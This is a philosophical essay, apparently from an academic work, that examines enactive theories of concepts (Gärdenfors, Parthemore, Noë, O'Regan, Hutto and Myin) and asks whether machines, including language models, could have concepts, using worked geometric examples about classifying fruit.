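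The proposal also fits Rosch's finding that some members of a category are more typical than others, since some points in a convex region are more central than others. One can also derive the regions from the prototypes by assigning each point in the space to the nearest prototype. This produces a Voronoi tessellation, whose cells are always convex if distance is measured in a straight line. A prototype need not be anything that exists. A prototypical bird, for example, has a certain shape but no particular age.

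### A worked example

Suppose someone sorts fruit by sweetness and size, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Her prototype of a lime is at (2, 2), which is sour and small, and her prototype of an orange is at (8, 4). She then comes across an unfamiliar fruit at (4, 5), which is fairly sour but slightly larger than her typical orange. Pythagoras's theorem gives its distance from each prototype:

- from the lime, √((4 − 2)² + (5 − 2)²) = √13, or about 3.61
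- from the orange, √((4 − 8)² + (5 − 4)²) = √17, or about 4.12

The fruit is nearer to the lime, so she classifies it as a lime. The boundary between the two concepts consists of the points equally far from both prototypes. If x is sweetness and y is size, the squared terms cancel, leaving the straight line 3x + y = 18. Because the boundary is straight, any point between two points on the same side is also on that side, which makes the regions convex.

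The calculation treats sweetness and size as equally important. If she is packing fruit into crates, size matters more. Suppose she counts the squared difference in size four times:

- from the lime, √(4 + 4 × 9) = √40, or about 6.32
- from the orange, √(16 + 4 × 1) = √20, or about 4.47

The fruit now belongs with the oranges, although neither it nor the prototypes have changed. Any weight above 1.5 on the difference in size would have had this effect. The boundary is now 3x + 4y = 27, which is still a straight line.

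So the concept's boundary depends on the weights, and the geometry doesn't explain where they come from. Gärdenfors holds that psychological measurement should settle the structure of the space, and an experimenter could estimate the weights from someone's judgements of similarity. But this wouldn't explain why she has those weights or why they change when she starts packing. A spreadsheet could also do the calculation with whatever weights its user typed in, and nobody would say that it had the concept LIME. The geometry describes how concepts are organised, but this organisation can't be enough to make something a conceptual agent.

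Gärdenfors gives action a place in the theory by suggesting that concepts such as CHAIR are regions of a space of actions. Something is a chair mainly because it lets one person sit with her back supported, and its colour and weight hardly matter. He also suggests that people represent an action as a pattern of forces over time. In support, he cites films by the psychologist Gunnar Johansson of actors in a dark room with light bulbs attached to their joints. Viewers who saw only the moving dots recognised walking, running or dancing within tenths of a second. But Gärdenfors treats the space of actions as something the perceiver represents. Action is part of what some concepts are about, and the theory doesn't yet say that acting is what makes a concept.

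### One space for all of an agent's concepts

In *The Unified Conceptual Space Theory*, Parthemore (2013) presents the theory as the first explicitly enactive theory of concepts. It locates concepts in the interaction between the agent's brain and the opportunities for action that the environment offers, rather than in either one alone. In the fruit example, LIME would be a way in which someone who tastes, handles and packs fruit deals with it, rather than a picture in the person's head or a natural kind in the orchard.

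Gärdenfors describes separate spaces for colour, sound, shape and so on. Parthemore brings them together in a single "space of spaces" with three axes that apply to every concept. Parthemore and Whitby illustrate them with the concept LIE:

| Axis | In one direction from LIE | In the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | MORAL ACTION, which is more general | CHEATING ON YOUR TAXES, which is more specific |
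| Abstraction | LIE ABOUT A LIE, which is more abstract | MASK, a physical false face |
| Alternatives | Lies of omission | Lies of commission |

The axis of alternatives comes from varying a concept's own dimensions. For example, two dimensions of LIE are how much the speaker leaves out and how much false information she includes, and changing these turns one sort of lie into another.

A concept is also linked to other concepts, which may be far away in the space. Some are its components, or parts. Others are its parameters, the dimensions along which it must have some value. The rest are contextuals, which often accompany it but aren't essential. For LIE, the components might include a speaker and a statement, how much the speaker leaves out would be a parameter, and guilt would be a contextual, because people can lie without feeling guilty.

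Nothing in the space is purely an individual. DOG, for example, is one kind of animal and also a class of breeds. Parthemore, in *From a Sensorimotor to a Sensorimotor++ Account of Embodied Conceptual Cognition*, applies the same reasoning to a pet called Fella, who is a particular dog and also a class of all Parthemore's experiences with him. This helps show how even a concept of one thing can be reused, since each encounter with Fella is a new occasion to apply the concept.

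Parthemore turned the theory into a computer program that lets users draw maps of their own concepts, so its structure is definite enough to program. But the program only displays concepts that belong to its users.

Parthemore's compromise between seeing concepts as things and seeing them as abilities left unclear how to describe an agent that never reflects on its concepts. Parthemore and Whitby allow that some agents' concepts are almost entirely know-how, which only an observer would describe as things. A crow could then have concepts without ever thinking about them. Parthemore also uses "representation" narrowly, only for cases where some agent takes one thing to stand for another. If the crow never does this, it has concepts but no representations. The account must still explain how the crow's abilities combine into new thoughts, which representations were supposed to explain.

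### Why concepts never stop changing

Many theories allow concepts to change. Parthemore argues that they always do, because every situation differs at least slightly from all earlier ones, so a concept has to adapt to apply to it. Parthemore's example is TESSERACT, the concept of a four-dimensional cube. Parthemore first heard the word when a teacher read a children's novel aloud, and understood it only as a cube with an extra dimension. At secondary school Parthemore learned that a tesseract has eight cubes for its faces, as a cube has six squares. Explaining the idea to a ten-year-old and building a model from toothpicks and gumdrops each changed the concept a little more.

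The argument doesn't quite establish its conclusion, because a concept can apply to something new without changing. The person with the fruit can measure its distance from her two prototypes and leave both where they are. A prototype moves only if she learns from the case. If her lime prototype is the average of nine limes, and she counts the new fruit as a tenth, the average shifts from (2, 2) to (2.2, 2.3). This does change the concept, but the change comes from updating it, which is a further step after applying it.

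Kaipainen and colleagues accept that good evidence of an unchanging concept would count strongly against their view. The usual candidate is PI, but they reply that even PI changes as mathematics develops, because people understand the number in relation to a theory of numbers, and that theory has grown to include imaginary numbers. Fodor would say that only our beliefs about pi have changed. Parthemore thinks that beliefs help to make a concept what it is, so learning something new about pi changes the concept, but also thinks that where one concept ends and another begins is ultimately arbitrary. If any new belief counts as a change in the concept, the claim that concepts are always changing is unsurprising, and it would be difficult to find evidence against it.

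### Protoconcepts

If people acquire concepts by applying the ones they already have, they need something to start with. Parthemore proposes that people are born with three protoconcepts, which are dispositions to encounter the world as containing objects, happenings and properties. In English these correspond roughly to nouns, verbs, and adjectives and adverbs. A few other protoconcepts derive from them, including a basic sensitivity to space and time. There are also connectors, which join or separate things and correspond roughly to "and", "and then", "either but not both" and "the same as". Parthemore claims that every concept anyone has can be traced back to this starting set.

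Protoconcepts lack three features of concepts. They are not productive, because there are too few of them to yield an unlimited number of thoughts. Nobody can revise them, because they apply to every situation, so no situation could show that they were wrong. And the agent has no endogenous control over them, because they are innate and she can't decide to stop seeing the world in terms of objects.

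The last two reasons are better than the first. Two digits are enough to write infinitely many numbers, so a small stock of elements isn't in itself an obstacle to productivity, especially when the elements come with connectors. An infant presumably lacks the ability to use them in that way.

Parthemore says that a protoconcept is whatever reliably tracks the right thing in the environment, and that there is nothing more to say about it. Fodor says the same about simple concepts in general. So they agree that such states exist, but disagree about whether these states are already concepts or only the material from which an agent makes them.

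Parthemore offers no direct evidence for protoconcepts, but argues that we should accept them because they explain how something without concepts could come to have some. Whether or not this is right about infants, the need for protoconcepts doesn't seem to rule out machines with concepts. Parthemore leaves open whether protoconcepts come from genes, development in the womb or something else, so an engineer might be able to build them into a machine.

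### What makes a difference matter

Protoconcepts don't direct an infant's attention. The neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese and the linguist George Lakoff argue that concepts require only sensing and moving. On their view, thinking about grasping means simulating the act with part of the movement suppressed. Parthemore objects that the concept GRASP also applies to grasping an idea and to grasping objects unlike any the thinker has handled before, so it must be more than any particular act.

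The sensorimotor theory that O'Regan and Noë set out in 2001 faces a related problem. Someone holding a bottle knows how thousands of possible movements would change what she feels, but she can't tell from this knowledge which of them is worth making. Something has to make a few possibilities stand out from the rest, a quality philosophers call salience.

Parthemore's amended version, "sensorimotor++", adds two things to the theory. The first is bodily feeling, which includes emotion and awareness of the body's internal state and position. A hungry person notices the fruit, and a person in pain notices whatever is pressing on her foot. O'Regan has told Parthemore that the lack of any account of bodily feeling was one of the 2001 paper's significant limitations. The second is the capacity to represent, which conceptual agents need to think about grasping in general, apart from the present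 moment.

This partly explains the weights in the fruit example. Size counts for more when she is packing because of what she wants, which ultimately depends on how things feel to her. Parthemore suggests that the most basic kind of salience comes from an organism's need to survive, but admits that this is a "promissory note". If the suggestion is right, an agent with nothing at stake would have no basis of its own for weighting one dimension more than another. The theory's treatment of machines depends more on this idea than on the geometry.

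### The cycle of intention and action

Kaipainen and colleagues try to describe in detail how an agent reshapes its space. In their model, the agent picks the dimensions to suit what it is trying to do, whereas Gärdenfors takes the dimensions and the similarities among things as given. They call a dimension a distinctor when the agent uses it to divide a concept. In the fruit example, size would be the distinctor for someone packing crates.

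The model is a loop with four steps. One example is an infant who can already distinguish herself from other people and needs to find out whom to trust.

1. The infant has a goal and turns to a concept that might serve it, in this case OTHER PEOPLE. She need not be aware of doing so.
2. She settles on a distinctor that looks likely to help, which is whether people smile back.
3. She smiles at someone and sees what happens.
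4. If the distinction proves useful, she keeps it, and now has a concept of people she can trust and a concept of people she is less sure about.

The result affects what she attends to next, so the loop starts again. The model adapts the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's account of practical reasoning, in which someone wants a result, believes that only a certain action will bring it about, and therefore sets out to take that action. Von Wright's account ends there, but in the loop the outcome also tests the concept that guided the action.

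Kaipainen and colleagues suggest three considerations for choosing a distinctor. First, it should not repeat what the agent already knows. There is no point in dividing affluent people by wealth, but dividing them by how long their families have had money separates inherited wealth from new wealth. The proposed measure is

nr(Q) = 1 − max corr(Q, Qᵢ)

where Q is the candidate dimension and the second term is its highest correlation with any other dimension. The measure is meant to run from 0 for a redundant dimension to 1 for an independent one. As it stands, however, it goes wrong when correlations are negative. If the only other dimension is sweetness, and sourness is just sweetness measured backwards, their correlation is −1 and sourness gets a score of 2, although it adds nothing. Ignoring the sign of the correlation would solve this.

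Second, a good distinctor separates things into clusters. One measure of this is the widest gap between neighbouring items on a scale from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. If five fruits have sizes of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, the widest gap is 0.6, which suggests dividing them into three small fruits and two large ones. Third, the division shouldn't be too lopsided. If 90 of 100 fruits fall on one side, the ratio of the smaller group to the larger is 10 to 90, or about 0.11, and the smaller group may just be oddities.

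The agent then raises each score to a power between 0 and 1 that reflects how much that consideration matters to it, and multiplies the results. A power of 0 removes the consideration. Suppose one dimension scores 0.9 for independence and 0.3 for clustering, while another scores 0.4 and 0.8. If both considerations have a power of 1, the products are 0.27 and 0.32, so the second dimension scores higher overall. If the agent cares less about clustering and gives it a power of 0.5, the products become about 0.49 and 0.36, and the first dimension scores higher.

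People can set these considerations aside. For example, a teacher may want three equal-sized groups for mathematics lessons even though the pupils' marks show no gaps. Kaipainen and colleagues think the teacher is right to ignore the lack of clusters. They don't claim that people literally do these calculations.

This improves on a space with fixed dimensions because it explains why the same person might divide the same things differently on different days. But it only partly explains where the weights come from. The powers in the formula are weights too, and the agent's intentions determine them. Kaipainen and colleagues regard the drive to survive as one of the most basic foundations of intention, so their view is close to Parthemore's suggestion about salience.

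### Whether anyone can test the theory

Parthemore (2015), in *Specification of the unified conceptual space, for purposes of empirical investigation*, notes that researchers have done little to test rival theories of concepts against evidence, and that the limited work on conceptual spaces is the one obvious exception. Yet Kaipainen and colleagues, who support the theory of conceptual spaces, say that no version they know of is currently testable, let alone falsifiable.

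The claim that concepts are mostly convex is the closest the theory comes to a testable prediction. A study of colour terms across cultures supports it, though the claim has exceptions. GENTILE covers everyone who isn't Jewish, and OUTLIER covers whatever is far from the typical cases in any direction, so neither is convex. Nearly any theory based on prototypes also implies that concepts are mostly convex, so convexity gives no reason to prefer the enactive version of the theory to Gärdenfors's original.

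The distinctively enactive parts of the theory are the hardest to test. Kaipainen and colleagues hope that the claim about constant change will lead to experiments, but they also say that the changes may be invisible to an observer and recognisable only by reconstructing them later. If so, a failure to find any change would prove little. They suggest a more promising experiment, in which people would watch films that set up different contexts and then sort the same items. If the sorting changed as the three considerations predict, this would support the model, although a theory in which people apply fixed concepts selectively might predict the same result.

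The model is also incomplete. When a child discovers that adults don't always have her interests at heart, many of her other concepts may have to change as well. Kaipainen and colleagues don't explain how much of the structure collapses in such a case. They also leave the relation between artificial neural networks and brains to future work. Until someone fills these gaps, the theory is better regarded as a proposal about how to describe concepts than as a finding about them, and any conclusion about machines that rests on it has the same status.

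### The verdict on artefacts

Parthemore and Whitby's view of machines combines this theory with claims about consciousness and life. Their argument goes as follows.

1. Anything that has concepts is conscious to some degree.
2. Anything conscious is alive.
3. So anything that has concepts is alive.
4. Being alive depends on how a system is organised, and not on what it consists of or how it came to exist.
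5. So an artefact with the right organisation could be alive, and being an artefact would not prevent it from having concepts.

The first premise is one half of Parthemore and Whitby's claim that concepts and consciousness depend on each other. The second is the most controversial and needs its own defence. For the fourth, they rely on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who define life as autopoiesis, the organisation of a system that continually produces its own parts and its own boundary. Maturana and Varela deliberately called such systems machines, because the definition doesn't mention cells, DNA or any other material. Parthemore and Whitby add that the system need not have evolved and could in principle have a very unusual history.

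If the first two premises are true, nothing lifeless has concepts. The fourth premise removes only one objection to artificial conceptual agents, and it doesn't show that anyone could build one. Parthemore and Whitby claim only that an artificial moral agent is conceivable and, at first sight, possible in theory. On their account every moral agent is also a conceptual agent, so if an artificial moral agent is possible, an artificial conceptual agent must be too.

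The same inference does not work for existing artefacts. Parthemore and Whitby say that no artefact they know of meets their standard for moral agency, but that standard includes conditions beyond those for having concepts.

| | To have concepts | To be a moral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A suitable body in an environment | Also a place among other moral agents |
| Concept of self | May be implicit | Explicit, so that the agent can hold itself responsible |
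| Other concepts | Any that it can recombine and call up | Also an explicit concept of morality and at least an implicit concept of a concept |
| Communication | Not required | Gestures, pictures or language |

A crow might well meet the conditions in the middle column without meeting those on the right. A machine might too, since the verdict on moral agency doesn't rule it out. But Parthemore and Whitby also reject claims that existing systems are conscious in any useful sense, and they know of no machine consciousness researcher who claims to have built something that is alive. Given their premises, either point implies that existing machines have no concepts.

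Parthemore and Whitby reached this conclusion in 2012, before today's language models existed, but their premises apply to these models too. A language model does not produce its own parts or maintain its own boundary, since engineers build and repair the computers it runs on. If concepts require life in this sense, the model has no concepts, however well it reasons. Showing what a machine can do would therefore not refute their argument, and their conclusion is only as well supported as its first two premises.

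They say that a researcher whose system isn't alive has to explain why people should still credit it with moral agency, and likewise for the other conditions. They don't want anyone to treat the conditions as true by definition. This position is more modest than the numbered argument suggests, because it allows that someone might give a good explanation, and they would then have to give up one of the premises.

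In *When is any agent a moral agent?*, Parthemore and Whitby (2013) call the question of whether artefacts can be moral agents a useful way into the subject but ultimately misleading, because the important question is what any agent needs to be one. They suggest using conceptual spaces to map the nature and extent of a given agent's moral agency, rather than applying a pass-or-fail test. A similar map of what a machine distinguishes would not settle whether the machine had concepts, because one could also draw such a map for the spreadsheet that sorts limes from oranges.

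### Whether systems that learn avoid building too much in

Parthemore also complains that designers of AI systems "build too much in". This complaint draws on the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. When a robot moves a cup, the cup's position changes, but the colour of the walls, the day of the week and countless other things stay the same. A program that reasons from explicit statements needs some way to infer what changes and what doesn't, and its designers can't list every fact that might matter. Parthemore concludes that designers should start with as little as possible, as evolution did with protoconcepts, and let the rest develop through interaction.

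This criticism is fair for systems whose designers write in their knowledge by hand, but it is much less clear that it applies to systems that learn from data. The developers of a language model choose the network's structure, how to cut text into tokens and the penalty for poor predictions. They don't specify that the world contains objects, happenings and properties, so in that respect the network starts with less than Parthemore's infant. Parthemore quotes Fodor's 2001 remark that no machine could yet translate everyday English into everyday Italian, summarise a text or learn much besides statistical generalisations. Language models have since learned from statistics to do the first two very well.

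A child learns most of her distinctions from people who already make them, so it is a fairly weak objection that the network's training text builds in distinctions, such as separate words for LIME and ORANGE. A stronger objection is that the network had no part in deciding which distinctions were worth making. In the dynamic model, the infant keeps a distinction because it helps her with something she is trying to do. During training, a network keeps whatever lowers a penalty that its developers chose, and they usually stop adjusting it before anyone uses it. Parthemore and Whitby, following the linguist Jordan Zlatev, insist that an agent's values must help preserve its own organisation and must not be imposed by its designers.

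But no animal chose its own starting values either. Evolution gave the infant hunger, pain and a tendency to return smiles. Since the infant's values and the network's both came from outside, the difference must be that hunger and pain help keep the infant alive, whereas lowering the penalty does nothing to keep the network in existence. So if a system learns, the objection that too much was built into it is no longer a separate one, because it depends on the premise that only living things have minds.

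## Concepts as skills for reaching the world

An enactive theory need not hold that only living things can have minds. *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) treats perceiving as a skilled activity, and machines can have at least some skills. Noë, a philosopher, later extended the theory to concepts. O'Regan, a psychologist, later argued that a robot could feel, whereas Noë now argues that computers cannot think. Since they started from the same theory, each must have added something to it to reach his conclusion.

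### Holding a bottle

O'Regan and Noë borrow an example from Donald MacKay, in which a blind woman holds a bottle. If she keeps her hand still, the receptors in her skin adapt, and after a while she gets very little sensation from the bottle. Yet she still feels that she has a bottle in her hand. O'Regan and Noë explain this by what she is ready to feel if she moves. If she slid her fingers a little, she would feel smooth glass. If she moved her hand up, her grip would narrow at the neck, and if she moved it down, she would reach a rough paper label. Her feeling of the whole bottle lies in her practical understanding of these changes, even though none of them is happening. She needn't be able to describe them, just as a cyclist needn't be able to describe how she balances.

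They give the same account of seeing a bottle, except that different movements matter. Blinking interrupts sight but not touch, and turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other. These regularities come from the sense organs, but others come from the object. Turning a pitcher, unlike turning a bottle, makes a handle disappear and come back.

O'Regan and Noë's account is meant to explain why seeing doesn't feel like hearing, although both reach the brain as nerve impulses. They compare the brain to engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the *Titanic* when a monster scrambles the cables. The engineers no longer know what the lights on their panel mean, but by pressing levers and watching what changes, they could work out which lights belong to the cameras and which to the robot arms.

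In one experiment that O'Regan and Noë cite, people learned to tell apart three unfamiliar symbols that looked like Chinese characters, and each symbol vanished as soon as the person's eyes moved. The participants needed hundreds of trials, and afterwards they often failed to recognise a symbol that appeared just half a degree from where they had learned it. This suggests that eye movements help people learn to recognise shapes. It doesn't show that seeing consists in exploring, because the participants did eventually learn with their eyes still. O'Regan and Noë don't claim that it does. They describe their theory as a framework that brings many findings together, and accept that each finding might have another explanation.

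Sensorimotor skill isn't enough for awareness, even on O'Regan and Noë's own account. A guided missile adjusts to the way its target's image shifts when the missile turns and shrinks when the missile slows down, so it has a kind of mastery of these regularities. A driver deep in conversation keeps her distance from the car in front without noticing that it is red. She becomes aware of the colour only when she uses her mastery in thinking, planning or talking, and O'Regan and Noë say the same would be true of a machine. The theory therefore relies on a capacity for thought that it doesn't explain.

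### Noë's case against intellectualism

Noë, in *Concept Pluralism, Direct Perception, and the Fragility of Presence* (2015), tries to supply the missing account of thought. Its main target is intellectualism, which Noë defines as the view that judgement is the one basic way of exercising understanding. On this view, perceiving and acting express understanding only because judgements guide them. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, for example, held that someone who sees the Pole Star really sees a pattern of light and represents it as the Pole Star. The philosopher Jason Stanley holds that an action is skilful because the agent's knowledge of truths guides it.

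Noë agrees that understanding is at work whenever people perceive and act, but denies that it has to come from judgement. Someone fluent in Classical Arabic simply reads the writing at the entrance to the Taj Mahal and can't see it as mere ornament. A scholar who finds odd marks on a robe in a Renaissance painting may have to work out whether they are writing at all. Only the scholar seems to be making a judgement. An intellectualist can reply that the reader also judges, but too quickly to notice, so how reading feels can't settle whether she does.

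A better argument against intellectualism is that it seems arbitrary. Making a judgement takes skill in using concepts, so one could just as well say that practical understanding is basic. And if an action can express understanding only when a judgement guides it, we need to explain how the judgement expresses understanding. Appealing to a further judgement raises the same question. If the first judgement can express understanding directly, there is no obvious reason why an action can't.

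Stanley's main defence is that knowing how to do something is a form of knowing that something is true. Noë objects that someone can know any number of truths about swimming without being able to swim. Stanley points out that an injured stunt performer may know how to do a stunt that she can't perform. Noë compares her to a swimmer with no water nearby, who can't swim at the moment but has not lost the ability. Stanley and Timothy Williamson have proposed that know-how is knowledge of a truth grasped in a distinctively practical way. That may be right, but it leaves most of know-how unexplained without an account of what grasping a truth practically involves.

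Noë thinks that some critics of intellectualism share its central mistake, which is to assume that concepts can operate only in judgements. Hubert Dreyfus argued that expert chess players don't use concepts or reasons in very fast games, because they have no time to judge. Evans, who formulated the Generality Constraint, argued that visual experience isn't conceptual, because it can differ from what a person judges. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. Noë adds that the look of the lines couldn't conflict with the person's knowledge unless both had the same kind of content. This is doubtful, because a map can conflict with a sentence about where a river runs even though the map isn't made of words.

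### One concept, many uses

If judgement isn't basic, someone can exercise the concept DOG in several equally genuine ways. She can write a treatise on dogs, recognise one across a park, or, while walking a dog, shorten the lead without thinking as another dog comes near. Noë calls these the judgemental, perceptual and active modes of understanding, and suggests there may also be a personal mode, seen for example in how close people stand to one another.

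Noë treats these as uses of one concept because he follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in thinking of a concept as a technique. People can exercise a single ability in many ways. For example, someone can show that she understands what a house is by building, painting or buying one. On this view, understanding the concept DOG means being able to do more or less all the things that people do with dogs in mind. The modes may still depend on one another, and Noë doubts that anyone could know what a tomato is if she could neither perceive tomatoes nor do anything with them.

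Noë then connects concepts with the 2001 theory. When someone looks at a tomato, its far side is present to her because she knows how to bring it into view. Something is present, in Noë's sense, if it is available to someone with the right skills. Concepts also make things available, so concepts and sensorimotor skills are both "skills of access". On this view, thinking and seeing are two styles of access to the same world, and they differ only in the way that seeing and touching do. Noë says that you can't see a laser projector if you don't know what one is. That seems too strong, since someone who had never heard of laser projectors could still see one on a shelf and avoid knocking it over. She couldn't see that it was a laser projector, though, and this weaker claim is enough for the theory.

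Noë calls the world's presence "fragile" because people's access to it can always fail, and they can tell that it might. This fragility differs from merely being able to make mistakes, since a mistake can go unnoticed. Someone reading a distant sign squints and leans forward, and the effort is part of how the sign looks to her. In conversation, people constantly misunderstand each other and then rephrase or ask what the other person meant. They can do this without stopping, because correcting misunderstandings is one of the purposes of talking.

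Concepts are fragile in the same way. Noë points out that ideas about matter have changed greatly over the last few hundred years, and that people have to work out what they mean by gender as they go along. Parthemore also thinks that concepts keep changing, because no two situations are quite alike. For Noë, they change because people have to keep repairing their grip on things and on what others mean. Noë's reason is easier to accept because it doesn't imply that every use changes a concept.

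### What there is to reach in DEMOCRACY

This account suits concepts like dog and tomato because people can walk around dogs and tomatoes, which they can't do with democracy. In their 2001 reply to critics, O'Regan and Noë compared a book in front of someone with a book on her desk in the next room. If she leans over or blinks, the book in front of her affects her senses differently, which they call bodiliness. If that book suddenly moves, it draws her eyes, which they call grabbiness. The book in the next room has neither feature, so she can only think about it, and the same is true of democracy. Kondor (2015), in *Theoretical Controversies—Terminological Biases*, notes that O'Regan's approach can explain in this way why many mental activities lack the feel of sensation.

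Noë's account can accommodate DEMOCRACY even though it isn't a sensorimotor skill. Someone who has the concept can vote, or run a meeting so that everyone has a say. She can see a line of people outside a school as voters waiting their turn, and argue about whether a country with elections but no free press is a democracy. If she isn't sure, she can read its constitution or ask people who live there. These are ways of finding out about real institutions, and she may do them well or badly. The account also makes sense of disagreements among people who use the concept about what it covers, since such disputes are part of using a fragile concept.

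Noë can deal with absent things in a similar way, because he thinks presence comes in degrees. In his view, even the space behind someone's head is present to her to some extent, and he has described the world as "present even in its absence". The book is still within reach, since it is only a short walk away, and a person who wonders in January where flies go can look for dead ones on the windowsill.

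The account has more trouble with things that don't exist. Suppose someone thinks there has never been a true democracy. If she is right, there is no true democracy for her to have access to, but her thought still makes sense. Noë could say that she has access to actual parliaments and elections and finds that they fall short. But to find this, she needs an idea of true democracy, and skill in dealing with actual parliaments doesn't obviously give her one. If "access" just means being able to think about something, the problem disappears, but then calling concepts skills of access no longer explains how people think about things.

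Noë also says little about how concepts combine. To meet the Generality Constraint, someone who thinks that democracy is slow and that ants are organised must also be able to think that ants are slow. Being able to run meetings and spot ants isn't enough for this. Concepts most naturally combine in judgement, which Noë includes among the modes of understanding, but this gives judgement a special role after all. Shortening the lead would exercise the concept DOG, and not just be a useful habit, only if the dog walker could also think about dogs, though judgement wouldn't have to guide every skilful action. Noë allows for this, since the modes may depend on one another, and says that perhaps only someone who can judge can perceive.

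### Whose skills they are

A skill has to belong to someone, but Thompson objected in 2007 that the sensorimotor theory explains perception by a kind of knowledge without saying who or what has it. This matters because a missile's guidance system can respond correctly to its target, yet we have no reason to think that anything appears to the missile.

Thompson (2005), in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, calls the underlying difficulty the "body-body problem". The problem is how the body a person experiences from the inside relates to that same body as a living organism that a biologist can study. Thompson's answer appeals to sensorimotor activity and to the way an organism maintains itself. Thompson thinks this self-maintenance gives the organism its own point of view and a basic form of selfhood.

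The commentary published with Noë's 2015 paper makes a similar objection. If thinking and perceiving are both ways of gaining access to the world, there must be a subject who gains it, and that subject unites the two. But according to the commentary, Thompson's answer is incomplete because it equates the subject with a single body. People learn their skills from others and keep using them with others, so on this view their relationships are part of what makes them subjects.

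Noë admits that describing presence as something people "achieve" can make perceivers sound like solitary heroes, but denies ever having meant this. Noë replies that nobody could be a shortstop without baseball's other positions and its history, but the man who plays shortstop would exist even if he had never taken up the game. Noë thinks a person is likewise partly made up of social roles, such as daughter or employer, but a living human being has to exist before anyone can take on those roles. Noë therefore asks what it would mean for the human being, as well as the person, to be social.

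This is a good reply to the commentary's claim about relationships, but it doesn't answer Thompson. It attributes human skills to human organisms without explaining what makes an organism a subject. We can usually ignore that question for human beings, because we already take them to be subjects, but we can't ignore it for a robot.

### The robot and the pianist

In 2001, both founders thought that a robot could have experiences. They imagined a robot whose body gave its interactions with objects bodiliness and grabbiness, and which had practical knowledge of how its sensations depended on its movements. It could also use information about what it was doing when it planned and acted. They wrote that there would be something it is like for this robot to perceive, and that the robot would agree.

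Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio objected that robots that play ping-pong already seemed to meet these conditions, though hardly anyone would think that they had visual experience. O'Regan and Noë replied that such a robot was far too simple, with limited sensorimotor skills and no intentions, thoughts, concepts or language. Block objected that one could program a laptop with the few sensorimotor contingencies available to someone who was paralysed and almost completely blind. O'Regan and Noë answered that a laptop could store those contingencies but could not have the practical skill, because it has no body to move.

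The reply about ping-pong requires a robot to have concepts before it makes sense to credit it with experience, so the argument has to assume that a robot could have concepts and can't show it. O'Regan has since defended part of this assumption by arguing that access consciousness is a cognitive capacity that shows itself in behaviour, so there is no logical obstacle to building it into a robot. Feel seems harder to build, because it isn't clear what people mean by it. O'Regan identifies three properties that a theory of feel should explain: feels differ from one another, their differences have a structure (red is more like pink than like black), and they have a sensory presence that thoughts lack. The sensorimotor theory offers an explanation of each, and O'Regan thinks it leaves no further mystery about feel.

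Degenaar and O'Regan (2015), in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, draw a parallel with intelligence. A machine that can do only one thing isn't intelligent, but it may need only a broad set of abilities, used flexibly, to become so, with no special ability for intelligence. They ask whether consciousness might work in the same way, and defend the view that perceptual consciousness consists in perceptual capacities and the behaviour that expresses them. Being alive might help an organism acquire those capacities without being part of its consciousness, just as builders may need scaffolding to build a stone bridge, though the scaffolding isn't part of the finished bridge. O'Regan therefore adds to the shared theory the premise that a rich enough set of capacities is sufficient for perceptual consciousness, whatever has them. Netland (2022), in *The lived, living, and behavioral sense of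 perception*, replies that this leaves out the meaning things have for a perceiver, and that we have to think of the perceiver as a living body.

Noë has moved in Netland's direction. In *Rage against the machine* (2024), he argues that computers don't think or even compute, because people do these things with them. His main example is the piano. Its keys determine which notes a pianist can play, and its layout forces her to adapt her hands and posture. She finds this hard, and the struggle gives her something to make music from. If she only did what the instrument required, she would be a player piano, a machine that plays by itself. Noë thinks language is similar, because speakers argue about what words mean and change the language by using it. On his account, people do all this because they are easily disturbed and have concerns of their own, whereas computers have no concerns and invent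 no new games or language.

Some parts of this argument are weaker than others. A language model will invent a game when asked, and it can question the wording of a request or revise its own answer. Computers can also now process recordings of speech directly, which weakens Noë's claim that they can work only with inputs someone can specify formally and that speech, unlike text, can't be specified this way. Noë could reply that a recording leaves out the speaker's needs and projects, and that the invented game matters to the person who asked for it and not to the machine. Both replies depend on Noë's extra premise that skills amount to thinking only if they belong to someone who can find things difficult and who cares how they turn out.

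This premise develops the idea of fragility, since the possibility of failure can be apparent only to someone. It also begins to answer Thompson's question about who has the skills. But the essay gives little reason to believe that an artefact could never have concerns. It quotes the philosopher of biology Hans Jonas, who traced having a world back to irritability, and it treats computers' lack of concerns as plain fact. O'Regan could accept that thinkers need concerns and argue that engineers might build that capacity too.

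Noë's essay doesn't strictly contradict the 2001 paper, which says only what would be true of a robot that engaged with the world thoughtfully. Noë can accept this and deny that any computer could engage with the world in that way. But O'Regan's and Noë's premises lead to different conclusions about a robot that could recognise dogs, walk them and reason about them, and that had no concerns of its own. If we combine Noë's account of concepts with O'Regan's premise, the robot has the concept DOG, but on Noë's premise it would lack the concept even if we gave it more skills.

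## Concepts as products of shared practice and language

Parthemore and Noë both begin with a single agent dealing with things. Other enactivists think concepts come from what people do together, above all from talking to one another. This makes language models a harder case than robots, because developers train them on an enormous written record of people talking. A model might have picked up our concepts from that record, or only the traces people leave when they use them.

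### Why carrying information isn't enough

Hutto and Myin, who defend radical enactivism, argue that nature by itself supplies only information, in the sense that one thing varies reliably with another. Content requires something more, because a state with content can be wrong. For example, a tree grows roughly one ring a year, so its rings carry information about its age, but they don't describe the tree as eighty years old, either correctly or incorrectly.

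If someone holds a match under the metal strip in a thermostat, the heating turns off even in a freezing room. The strip bends exactly as it always does at that temperature, so we can call this a mistake only by comparing what it did with what people installed it to do. Hutto and Myin think a brain cell that fires when a fly goes past is no different in this respect. They call the task of explaining how information could amount to content the Hard Problem of Content, and they don't think anyone has solved it.

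Fodor tried to explain error in purely causal terms. As Heras-Escribano, Travieso and Lobo (2024) explain in *An Affordance-Based Approach to the Origins of Concepts*, he proposed that one response can depend on another but not the other way round. Raisins sometimes trigger the symbol FLY, but only because flies do. If flies stopped triggering it, raisins would stop too, whereas flies would go on triggering it even if raisins didn't. So the symbol is about flies, and applying it to a raisin is an error. This account picks out flies without mentioning anyone's purposes. But a dog that has learned to salivate at a bell does so only because it salivates at food, and nobody thinks the dog is mistaken about the bell. Fodor could reply that salivating isn't a symbol, but then his proposal explains what a symbol is about only if we already assume it is a symbol.

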